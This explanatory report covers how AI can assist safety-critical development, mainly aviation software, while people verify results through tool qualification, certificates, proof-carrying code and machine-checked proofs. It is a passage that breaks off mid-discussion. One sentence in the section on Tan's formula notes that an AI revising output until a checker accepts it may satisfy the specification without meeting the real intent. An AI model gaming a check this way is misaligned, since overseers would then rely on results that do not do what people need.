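# Using AI to speed up safety-critical research and development while people can still verify the results

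## What must be shown before a safety-critical product is accepted, and where does AI come in?

A product is safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people, or do major harm to the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor protection systems, railway signalling and many medical devices. Before such a product goes into service, its developer has to persuade a regulator that it is safe enough. Engineers call the goal assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence that the regulator and others can examine, that the product meets its safety requirements.

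AI systems now do some of the work of developing safety-critical products. Developing an aircraft's flight control computer is a good example of this work, because aviation has written its procedures down in great detail. The computer takes commands from the pilots or the autopilot, reads the sensors, and adjusts the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft ten or more times a second.

### From requirement to approval

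*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the traditional path into eight steps, and the early ones don't involve code. Engineers first describe the environment, including the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the crew, the sensors, and how often each kind of sensor fails. They then write the system requirements, which state what effects the computer must have on that environment but not how it will produce them. For example, in altitude-hold mode it must keep the aircraft within a certain range of heights. Next, in hazard analysis, they look for circumstances, such as an uncommanded dive, in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm.

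The worse a failure would be, the less often it may happen. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, limits a "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" one, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" one, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft.

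That last figure goes back to the 1960s, when the British authority responsible for approving Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, so it wanted the rate of those accidents to stay below one in 10 million. Checking the combined risk of every hazard against that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which comes to one in a billion. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed with its help have had an acceptable record in service, and it tells applicants to use it alongside engineering judgement. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

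Safety requirements are based on the hazards and restrict what the system may do and how often it may fail. Someone then has to check whether the requirements address all the hazards. This check is part of validation, which means showing that the specified product does what people need in the real world. It often has to be repeated, because a safety measure can introduce new hazards. If fire in the electronics bay is a hazard, the team adds a fire suppression system and then has to consider what happens when that system malfunctions.

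Once the requirements are settled, the team writes a specification, a precise statement of what the computer must and must not do, and builds hardware and software to match. Verification means showing that the hardware and software meet the specification. People mostly do this by reviewing the code, running programs that scan it for known kinds of error, and testing it. Occasionally they use formal verification, in which a machine checks each step of a mathematical proof that the program or design meets its specification.

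The usual guideline for airborne software is DO-178C, the current version of a document first published in 1982. It grades software by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from level E, which has no objectives, to level A, which has the most demanding ones (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, counts 71 objectives for the most critical software. Some of them involve comparing two layers of documents. The software's high-level requirements must correctly reflect everything in the system requirements and add nothing that the system requirements did not call for.

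The accident record is a good reason to keep verification and validation distinct. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification, even though the methods are elementary. They attribute the accidents to failures of validation, meaning that the requirements missed something. Their worst example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, with great loss of life, after an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to one faulty airflow-angle sensor. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of that single fault. The claim about accidents is sweeping, though Rushby made a similar one in 2015, when he wrote that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software.

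The last step is to assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the computer will not pitch the aircraft down without a command. Narrower claims together support the main one, such as that the software ignores a sensor that disagrees with the others and that the hardware detects corrupted memory. Test results, proofs and review records support these narrower claims. Holloway and Graydon add two components: the context, meaning the definitions and operating conditions within which the argument holds, and the assumptions, which the argument uses without defending. Their example is an argument that a product is safe because the developer has eliminated all identified hazards, which assumes that someone identified all the credible ones.

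Such an argument is not a proof, and Rushby expects each step only to justify its claim strongly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers. They want the people who build the case to record their doubts in it, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The regulator then decides on the product as a whole. The FAA approves aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because a hazard exists only in context.

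A recent event shows that assumptions can hide serious problems. In late November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. An A320 flying from Cancun to Newark had briefly pitched down on its own, and the suspected cause was its elevator aileron computer, a flight control computer of the sort described here. The aircraft had the newest version of that computer's software, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, and Airbus determined that going back to the previous version removed the risk. A working paper at ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, attributes the problem to a vulnerability in the combination of software and hardware that lets a particle strike alter stored data. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported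 that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected.

If that diagnosis is right, a line-by-line proof of the program's correctness that assumed memory keeps what the program stores would not have prevented the aircraft from pitching down. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that has to be right for an assurance claim to hold, including the specification, the checking tools and assumptions like this one about the physical world.

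### Why testing alone cannot show it

There would seem to be a simpler course, which is to run the computer until everyone is satisfied. Arithmetic rules it out.

Suppose the computer runs for *n* hours without a failure, and treat each hour as an independent trial with the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run would be. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

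(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p* the left side is approximately e^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0, and the bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support, at most, a claim of fewer than 3 failures per thousand hours. A claim of less than one failure per billion hours needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 57 years to log those hours, provided that nothing failed and nobody changed the software during that time.

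*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, goes through the possible ways around this. Its target is even stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies of a system that just met the target were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

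Even if a flight computer's software improves steadily as testers remove bugs, testing it to the required reliability would take far too long. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failing on a given input was 98 per cent after testers had removed one bug and 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. A flight computer handling ten inputs a second needs a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that figure, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time makes the task practical for some slow systems, but not for flight controls. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can try out in a tenth of a second per input, needs little more than a year of testing.

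Another approach is redundancy, where several teams write separate versions of the program and the versions vote. If each version fails rarely and independently, the chance that they fail together is tiny. But Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish this independence at such low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby think diverse versions almost certainly make a system safer, but that it is very hard to say by how much. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

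So when a flight computer enters service, nobody has measured its software against the one-in-a-billion figure. Tests can find errors and rule out a design, but passing many tests supports a much weaker claim than that figure. The FAA accepts that testing a complex system exhaustively may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It lets developers rely instead on what it calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse a malfunction would be, the more rigorous this work must be.

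A good argument from design can also rule out a failure that a probability estimate can only show to be unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil reactor might explode like a bomb. Pointing out that the core does not contain enough fissile material is far more convincing than calculating that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into an explosive arrangement. A proof that a program lacks some critical defect has the same advantage over statistical testing, because it covers every condition as long as its assumptions hold.

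The case for expecting careful work to produce a very low failure rate rests largely on the fact that it has done so before. Rushby cites the safety record of modern aircraft as one reason to trust DO-178C, but warns that the record is weaker evidence once the methods or the kinds of system change. People wrote the software behind that record, and their reviewers knew what mistakes colleagues tend to make, so it would be rash to assume that the record carries over to software written by AI.

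### Where AI enters

The change is most visible in coding. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann cites a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit is not safety-critical in the way a flight computer is, and it could be checked against the original program, which is not possible for a new design. The trial is still a striking sign of how little human work a first version now takes.

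In other parts of the path the examples are closer to plans or early tools:

- **Proposing designs.** Ammann lists microarchitectures, the internal layouts of processors, among the AI products that ought to come with guarantees.
- **Running simulations.** The same programme wants AI agents and human experts to build mathematical models of physical systems together. Engineers could use such a model of a power grid, for instance, to study how a controller behaves.
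- **Drafting documents.** Bloomfield and Rushby worked on Clarissa, a set of tools for writing safety cases that partly automates the choice and filling-in of standard arguments, and they expect language models to help put claims into a uniform, precise form.
- **Checking.** Ammann hopes for AI that combs a specification for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that human auditors know where to look.

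In all of these cases, AI helps to develop the product but is not part of it. When a model writes code for a flight computer, the computer runs ordinary code, not the model. People can read that code, test it or prove things about it, much as they would with code from a contractor they didn't know.

AI is harder to verify when it is part of the product, as when a neural network, a program that learned its behaviour from data, controls an aircraft's elevators. Verification relies heavily on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The alternative is to treat the network as a black box, using random tests and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, but they think this gives very low confidence. They would add a guard, a simpler component with much stronger assurance that checks the network's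 behaviour in flight. Whether AI is steering the aircraft or writing code during development, checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

An AI system might produce a hundred candidate designs for the flight computer in an afternoon, but before anyone has a reason to fly one, it needs its own hazard analysis, its own verification and an argument that a regulator can follow. If the same model supplies those as well, one misreading of the requirements can affect the design, the tests and the argument. Ammann writes that AI output is outgrowing the engineering and auditing routines developed for human authors, and that society stands to suffer failures that nobody prevents and to lose useful work that nobody dares to adopt. Ammann directs a programme to close that gap, and so has some interest in its being wide, but the accident record also supports the concern. The mistakes that brought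 aircraft down were in what people had asked the code to do, while AI has so far done most to speed up writing the code.

AI has made it easy to produce candidate results, but accepting one still takes evidence that people can examine. The results that matter are therefore human-verifiable, meaning that qualified people can confirm them without relying on the AI that produced them, either directly or with a checker. A checker is a program or procedure that accepts or rejects an AI's output by fixed rules, and that those people have independent reasons to trust. Industry already has a formal process, called tool qualification, for deciding when a development tool is reliable enough that its output doesn't need a full re-check. How much time AI saves over a whole project depends on how much of the work was originally drafting and how much was this kind of confirmation.

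## How can people check an AI's work without trusting the AI?

Engineers faced this question with software tools long before language models. A bug in a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, can put an error into a flight computer, and a bug in a test tool can hide an error already there. In aviation, the developer must either verify the tool's output or qualify the tool so that its output can go unchecked.

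### Qualify the tool or verify its output

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, a tool needs qualification when a developer uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a step in the guideline and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is meant to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the steps it replaces, according to the passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. In Europe, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), directs applicants to the same section.

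How much evidence the developer needs depends on what a bug in the tool could do and on how critical the software is. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, explains that DO-178C uses both factors to assign the tool one of five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| What a faulty tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
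| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where the developer also relies on the tool to drop or reduce other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the one step it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, lists what the developer must do at each level. It looks much like DO-178 because its writers started from that text, as AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains. Qualifying a code generator at TQL-1 is therefore a task on the scale of writing level A flight software. The tool needs its own requirements, code that engineers can trace back to them, and thorough tests. At TQL-5, the developer mainly has to state what the tool must do in this project and show that it does so.

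Other industries have similar rules. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, grades a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and by how likely other checks are to catch the malfunction. If later checks would almost certainly catch it, the tool needs no qualification. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has three classes for tools used during development. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that goes into the running program. T2 tools, such as test tools, can miss a fault but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, can create one. An AI coding assistant often runs inside a text editor, but it would seem to belong in T3 because its output goes into the program.

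A large language model is very hard to qualify. Even TQL-5, which demands little about how a tool was built, requires a definite statement of what the tool must do. The developer of a conventional code generator can define which inputs it accepts and what it must produce from each, but nobody can do this for a language model, because it accepts any text. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers wrote to meet particular requirements, and the same prompt can produce different code on different days. The supplier may also replace the model halfway through a project, and evidence about the old version is of little use in qualifying the new one.

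The remaining option is to verify the output, and the table shows that tools for this need less rigorous qualification. A tool that writes level A code has to reach TQL-1, while a tool that only checks such code needs TQL-4 or TQL-5. The requirements differ because a faulty generator can put an error into the aircraft, while a faulty checker can only miss one that is already in the code. A team can therefore leave the language model unqualified and spend its effort on a small conventional checker. But programs can do only part of the checking. For the rest of the 71 objectives that apply to level A software, people have to review the AI's code as they would a colleague's, so the AI saves them only the drafting.

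### Where the rules on AI tools stand

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed that AI tools may not need qualification if people "fully and independently" verify their outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes an approach, not a rule, and does not define full verification. Independence already has a meaning in the field. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the more critical a system is, the more separate its verification must be from its development, both technically and organisationally.

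Formal rules are further off, and most of the work on them concerns AI inside aircraft and air traffic systems. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to adapt them to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, by the 120mAGL Editorial Team at a website for drone operators, reports that the first draft excludes both AI verification tools that have no independent human check and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. This summary is second-hand, but it is consistent with EASA's position in September.

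In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of the third issue of its Concept Paper on AI, which extends its guidance to more techniques and to operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August. The agency plans to address development tools separately. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, listed "trustworthy AI tools" as a strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

The industry's main standard on the subject is behind schedule. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked since 2019 on ED-324, called ARP6983 in the United States. The draft opened for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December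 2026. The standard covers aircraft systems and equipment that contain machine learning, so a company that wants a language model to write conventional flight software still has the choice that DO-178C gives it.

The EU's AI Act, at least as worded, changes little for development tools. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, mainly AI used as a safety component of a regulated product or for certain listed purposes, such as the safe operation of electricity supply. A model that writes code for a flight computer is not a component of that computer, but an AI that recommends power plant output levels to a live control room might well be covered.

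The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general coding assistant would not qualify because it is sold for every purpose, though its users would rarely need the exemption. A separate exemption covers research and testing before an AI system reaches the market, but it applies to companies building AI, not to those using AI to build aircraft.

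The EU has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes no difference to tools outside the high-risk category. In aviation, the Act works mostly indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the aviation regulation so that EASA's own rules take the Act's requirements into account.

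### Finding an answer and checking it

Verifying an AI's output has to take less time than producing it by hand for any of this to help much, and for some problems it takes far less.

Suppose a grid operator needs 100 megawatts (MW) for the next hour. Plant A can supply up to 60 MW at 20 per MW, and plant B can supply any amount at 50 per MW. An AI proposes taking 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, for a total cost of 3,200. Anyone can easily check that the plan meets the demand and stays within A's limit. It is harder to check that the plan is the cheapest, because that seems to require comparing it with every other plan.

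The AI can settle that question by supplying a certificate, a mathematical object that lets anyone check a result more cheaply than finding it. Here, the certificate is one line of algebra, in which *A* and *B* stand for the megawatts taken from each plant:

20*A* + 50*B* = 50(*A* + *B*) − 30*A* ≥ 5,000 − 1,800 = 3,200

The left side is the cost of a plan, and the equality holds for any *A* and *B*. The two plants must together supply at least 100 MW, so 50(*A* + *B*) is at least 5,000. Plant A can supply at most 60 MW, so 30*A* is at most 1,800. Every plan that meets the demand therefore costs at least 5,000 − 1,800 = 3,200, and the AI's plan costs exactly that.

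The check works however the AI found the plan, even by a lucky guess, and a bad plan cannot pass it. If the AI had proposed 50 MW from each plant, at a cost of 3,500, it would have needed a proof that no plan costs less than 3,500, and no such proof exists. A weaker certificate is still useful. If the certificate used 45 and 25 instead of 50 and 30, the same argument would show only that every plan costs at least 4,500 − 1,500 = 3,000. The operator would then know that the AI's plan costs at most 200 more than the cheapest.

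The numbers 50 and 30 also measure how changes to the grid would affect its cost. One more megawatt of demand would add 50, because plant B would supply it, and one more megawatt of capacity at plant A would save 30. Mathematicians call a problem a linear program when its costs and limits are all simple sums, as they are here. Every linear program that has a cheapest plan also has a certificate of this kind. For a grid with thousands of plants, finding the plan and the multipliers takes a lot of computation, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

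Many problems are harder to check. If each plant must be either off or running above some minimum, the shortest known proof that a plan is the cheapest can be enormous. The same difficulty arises with SAT solvers, which look for a set of true-or-false values that meets a list of conditions. Engineers use them to find out whether any combination of inputs could put a design into a forbidden state. If the solver finds such a combination, that combination is the certificate, and anyone can try it. If there is none, the solver has to write out a proof, which an independent checker then goes through. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that some of these checkers have been formally verified. But the proofs can be very long. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, needed a proof of almost 200 terabytes to settle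 one question about colouring whole numbers.

Engineers can sometimes replace a hard check with a simpler one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how protection systems in nuclear plants keep pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow within set limits instead of sensing the core in detail. The limits rule out some safe states, but it is much easier to tell whether the plant is within them.

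### What still has to be right

The certificate for the power plan assumes that demand will be 100 MW. If demand turns out to be 110 MW, the grid will be 10 MW short even though the algebra is correct. The certificate also assumes plant A's limit, which may fall on a hot day, and it doesn't cover anything left out of the problem, such as a power line that cannot carry 60 MW.

These facts must also be right, so they belong to the trusted base. For the claim that this is the cheapest safe plan, the trusted base includes the demand figure, the capacity of plant A, the two prices, the assumption that no other limit matters, and the checker's arithmetic. It does not include the AI that proposed the plan, so people can check the claim without trusting that AI. If the same AI had also forecast the demand, it would be part of the trusted base, and a certificate about cost would not change that.

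In software the idea goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. Their problem was how an operating system could run a program from a stranger without letting it damage the computer's memory. The usual protection was to supervise the program while it ran, which slowed it down. Necula and Lee instead made the stranger responsible for proving that the program was safe. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the steps:

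1. The receiving computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory addresses that a program may read or change.
2. The program's author sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiving computer works through the program and derives a logical formula that can be true only if the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof really does prove that formula, and the program then runs at full speed.

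The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer holds and the computer rejects the program, or the proof still holds and the altered program is safe too. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages to pass on. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters protected in the usual ways.

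Proof-carrying code guarantees only what its safety policy specifies, so a packet filter that discards every message can still satisfy a policy about memory use. People must also trust the policy, the proof checker, the processor and the program that derives the formula to be proved. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) objected that this program was large and complicated. He proposed proving safety directly from a logical description of the processor, so that nobody would have to trust the program. Reducing the number and size of the trusted components makes it more realistic for people to examine all of them.

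An AI that writes both a program and its proof is in the same position as Necula's stranger. But most engineering work does not come with a proof, so people need another way to decide whether to accept a stress calculation, a maintenance summary or a choice between two designs.

### Choosing a check for each piece of work

Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, proposes making that decision separately for each small piece of a project. The scheme offers six ways to arrange the work, including two in which AI produces nothing.

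| Arrangement | What it guarantees | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic check:** a program tests each AI output against a formal specification | Every accepted output meets the specification | The specification misses part of the real requirement, or the checker has a bug |
| **Statistically calibrated admission:** a scoring rule, tuned on a sample with trusted answers, accepts or rejects each output | With a stated confidence, errors among accepted outputs stay below a set rate, and the rule accepts at least a set share | Any one accepted output may be wrong, and the guarantee lapses if the model or the kind of work changes |
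| **Human judgement with AI advice:** a person produces the result | An authorised, named person made the decision, and the record labels AI material as advice | Bad advice may sway the person |
| **Human adjudication of AI output:** AI drafts and a person decides | No AI draft goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance | The person may accept a wrong draft |
| **Retained conventional tool** | The result comes from an established tool working within its known limits | The engineer may have given the tool a poor model of the problem |
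| **No AI** | No AI output contributed to the result | The existing process may make its usual errors |

The first step is to decide whether to use AI. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, Tan keeps the tool. That would probably be the choice in the power-plan example, because ordinary optimisation software reliably solves linear programs and also produces the multipliers. If AI can't usefully contribute, or the organisation doesn't permit it to, people work without it. If AI can help but its output isn't allowed to be the final result, a person does the work with AI advice.

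For the remaining tasks, where an AI's output could become the final result, Tan prefers a deterministic check, then a calibrated rule, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The checker must already exist, with evidence that it works. If the evidence that an arrangement needs is missing, the task continues under the old process, without AI.

With a deterministic check, a poor AI mostly wastes time, because the checker rejects its mistakes. The checker may also reject good work, which Tan tolerates as a loss of efficiency, but it must never accept an output that breaks the specification. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish that it never will. More often the evidence is testing, review and a second implementation written by other people, which support the claim without proving it.

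Calibrated admission is for tasks where people can check a sample but not every case. Tan's hypothetical example is AI-written summaries of inspection records for many similar parts. Engineers check a sample of summaries, and a program scores each new one and accepts it if the score is high enough. The engineers can limit the error rate using the same calculation that shows why it is impractical to test a flight computer to one failure in a billion hours. If *k* accepted summaries from a fair sample contain no errors, and the engineers fixed the passing score in advance, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*k*. They need 299 error-free summaries to support a limit of 1 per cent, and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. If the program accepts only half of the summaries, they have to collect about twice as many. They also need a separate calculation for the share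 it accepts, because a program could avoid errors by accepting nothing.

These numbers mean nothing for a one-off design, because there is no population of similar designs to sample.

Tan warns against treating an answer as guaranteed to be correct because several AI models agree on it, and cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Agreement can contribute to a score, but somebody still has to measure how often models that agree are right.

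Having a person make the final decision guarantees that a human has authority over whether the work is accepted. The record shows who accepted it and what evidence they looked at, so an investigator can later find out what happened. This doesn't establish how often those decisions are wrong. People, including experts, tend to defer to automated advice, and Tan makes no claim about whether a person with an AI draft decides better or worse than one without.

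Conventional tools have a similar limit. A program that calculates stresses may solve its equations correctly every time, but if an engineer attaches a bracket at the wrong place in the model, the results won't apply to the real bracket.

### When does a checked AI do better than the existing process?

For work that recurs often enough to have meaningful error rates, Tan derives a formula for how much the chance of a correct result changes when a checked AI takes over:

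change = *P* × (*q* − *η* − *γ* + *ω*)

*P* is the share of tasks on which the check accepts the AI's output, and *q* is how often the existing process gets those tasks wrong. Among accepted outputs, *η* is the share that break the specification, and *γ* is the share that meet the specification but not the real requirement. *ω* corrects for outputs that break the specification but still meet the real requirement. The formula assumes that when the check rejects an output, whatever happens next works as well as the existing process would have.

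A sound deterministic checker rejects every output that breaks the specification, so *η* and *ω* are both zero and the share of correct results changes by *P* × (*q* − *γ*). As an invented example, suppose the check accepts 80 per cent of outputs and engineers would have got 2 per cent of those tasks wrong. If 0.5 per cent of accepted outputs are wrong in ways the specification does not cover, the share of correct results rises by 1.2 percentage points. If 3 per cent are, it falls by 0.8 points, even though the checker made no errors.

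The result depends on two quantities that are hard to measure. An organisation may know how often its engineers make mistakes overall, but the formula uses their error rate on the tasks that the check accepts, which may be the easy ones. Gaps in the specification are even harder to measure, because the checker cannot detect them. They may also matter more with AI than with people, because an AI that keeps revising its work until the checker accepts it has many chances to produce something that meets the specification but doesn't do what people intended.

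Tan also describes how dividing up the work can create a gap. Suppose a program checks the formal part of a requirement, and the project manager tells the human reviewer to look only at the rest. If a condition falls between the two, nobody checks it, though a reviewer reading the whole document might have noticed it. Somebody still has to decide whether the pieces together cover the whole requirement, and defend that decision.

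The scheme is new, and its support so far is mostly logical. Its guarantees follow from its definitions, and the paper reports only one trial, which Tan ran on the structural analysis of a wing spar. Tan also makes clear that sound checks on individual pieces do not guarantee a sound project. For example, a stress check can work as intended but be given wrong figures, in which case its result shows nothing about the actual wing.

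## How far can AI now write software with machine-checked proofs?

An AI that writes code for a flight computer could also write a proof that the code meets its specification. For a long time this was rarely practical because specialists needed years to write such proofs. AI systems now write many of them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified a complete operating-system kernel in 102 days by directing AI agents. The value of such a proof depends on exactly what it proves, which is easiest to see in a function of a few lines.

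### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a monitoring program needs the highest value in a list *a* of temperature readings:

```
highest(a):
    m = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < length(a):
        if a[i] > m:
            m = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

The specification's precondition, which must hold before the function runs, is that the list contains at least one reading. Its postcondition, which must hold when the function returns, is that *m* is at least as high as every reading and equal to one of them. Without the words "equal to one of them", a function that always returned a million degrees would meet the specification.

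A tester would run the function on some lists. A proof has to cover lists of every length, so it can't follow the loop pass by pass. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that *m* is the highest of the first *i* readings and that *i* is no greater than the length of the list. The proof has four steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start. When *i* is 1, the only reading so far is a[0], and *m* equals it. The precondition guarantees that a[0] exists.
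2. Each pass keeps the invariant true. If the next reading is higher than *m*, the program copies it into *m*, which is then higher than all the earlier readings. If not, *m* is still the highest. Then *i* goes up by one to take in the new reading.
3. When the loop stops, the postcondition follows. The loop stops only when *i* has reached the length of the list, so *m* is the highest of all the readings.
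4. The loop does stop, because *i* goes up by one on every pass.

In formal verification, a program checks each of these steps against the rules of logic. Code that calls `highest` needs a proof that its list isn't empty. The rest of the proof can then use the postcondition without referring to the function's code. Proofs of large programs combine thousands of pieces in this way.

The tools differ in how much of the proof they find themselves. Dafny and Verus, which works on Rust programs, are automatic provers. The programmer writes the precondition, postcondition and invariant next to the code, and the tool turns the remaining work into logical formulas for an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly called Coq) are proof assistants. Somebody has to write out the proof, with some help from automation, and a small core program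 checks every step. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of tool and describes the solvers as faster, but with no recourse when they run out of time. Proof assistants also require trust in less code, since their core checkers are much smaller than a solver and the software that prepares its formulas.

### The cost when people wrote the proofs

The usual yardstick is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a bug in it can affect everything else. In *seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues reported a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle that about 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines. It took about 20 person-years, including about 9 for tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel took about 2.

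The US defence research agency DARPA later tested whether verified software keeps attackers out. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ran from 2012 to 2017, rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and an autonomous Boeing helicopter. In the helicopter test, professional attackers started with control of a non-critical part of the mission computer. They could crash that part but couldn't reach the functions that kept the helicopter flying.

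Most of the helicopter's software had no proof and relied on seL4 for protection. Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe seL4's proofs as showing that untrusted components cannot interfere with critical ones. A failed attack doesn't show that every attack would fail. Still, the programme demonstrated a good use for laborious proofs, verifying a small core that stops failures elsewhere from spreading. Even that took 20 person-years of work, which few projects could spare.

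### From single functions to whole projects

Language models first made substantial progress on short programs. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published in 2025 by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, contains 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, an off-the-shelf model had to write a program that passed the checker. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so the rates don't show how much of the gap came from the language.

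*AlgoVeri*, by Zhao and colleagues (2026), removed that difference by using the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, with identical preconditions and postconditions. Models again did best in Dafny and worst in Lean. We would expect this if much of the success in Dafny comes from the solver, which finds proof steps that a model has to write out in Lean.

Newer models have surpassed the low success rates reported earlier for proof assistants. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists eight AI systems for Rocq, from 2019 to 2026, that proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems in their tests. Most made the model follow a fixed procedure, such as predicting one proof step at a time. Kan and colleagues instead gave each whole theorem to Claude Code, a general coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. Whenever Rocq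 rejected an attempt, the tool received the error message and tried again, up to thirty times.

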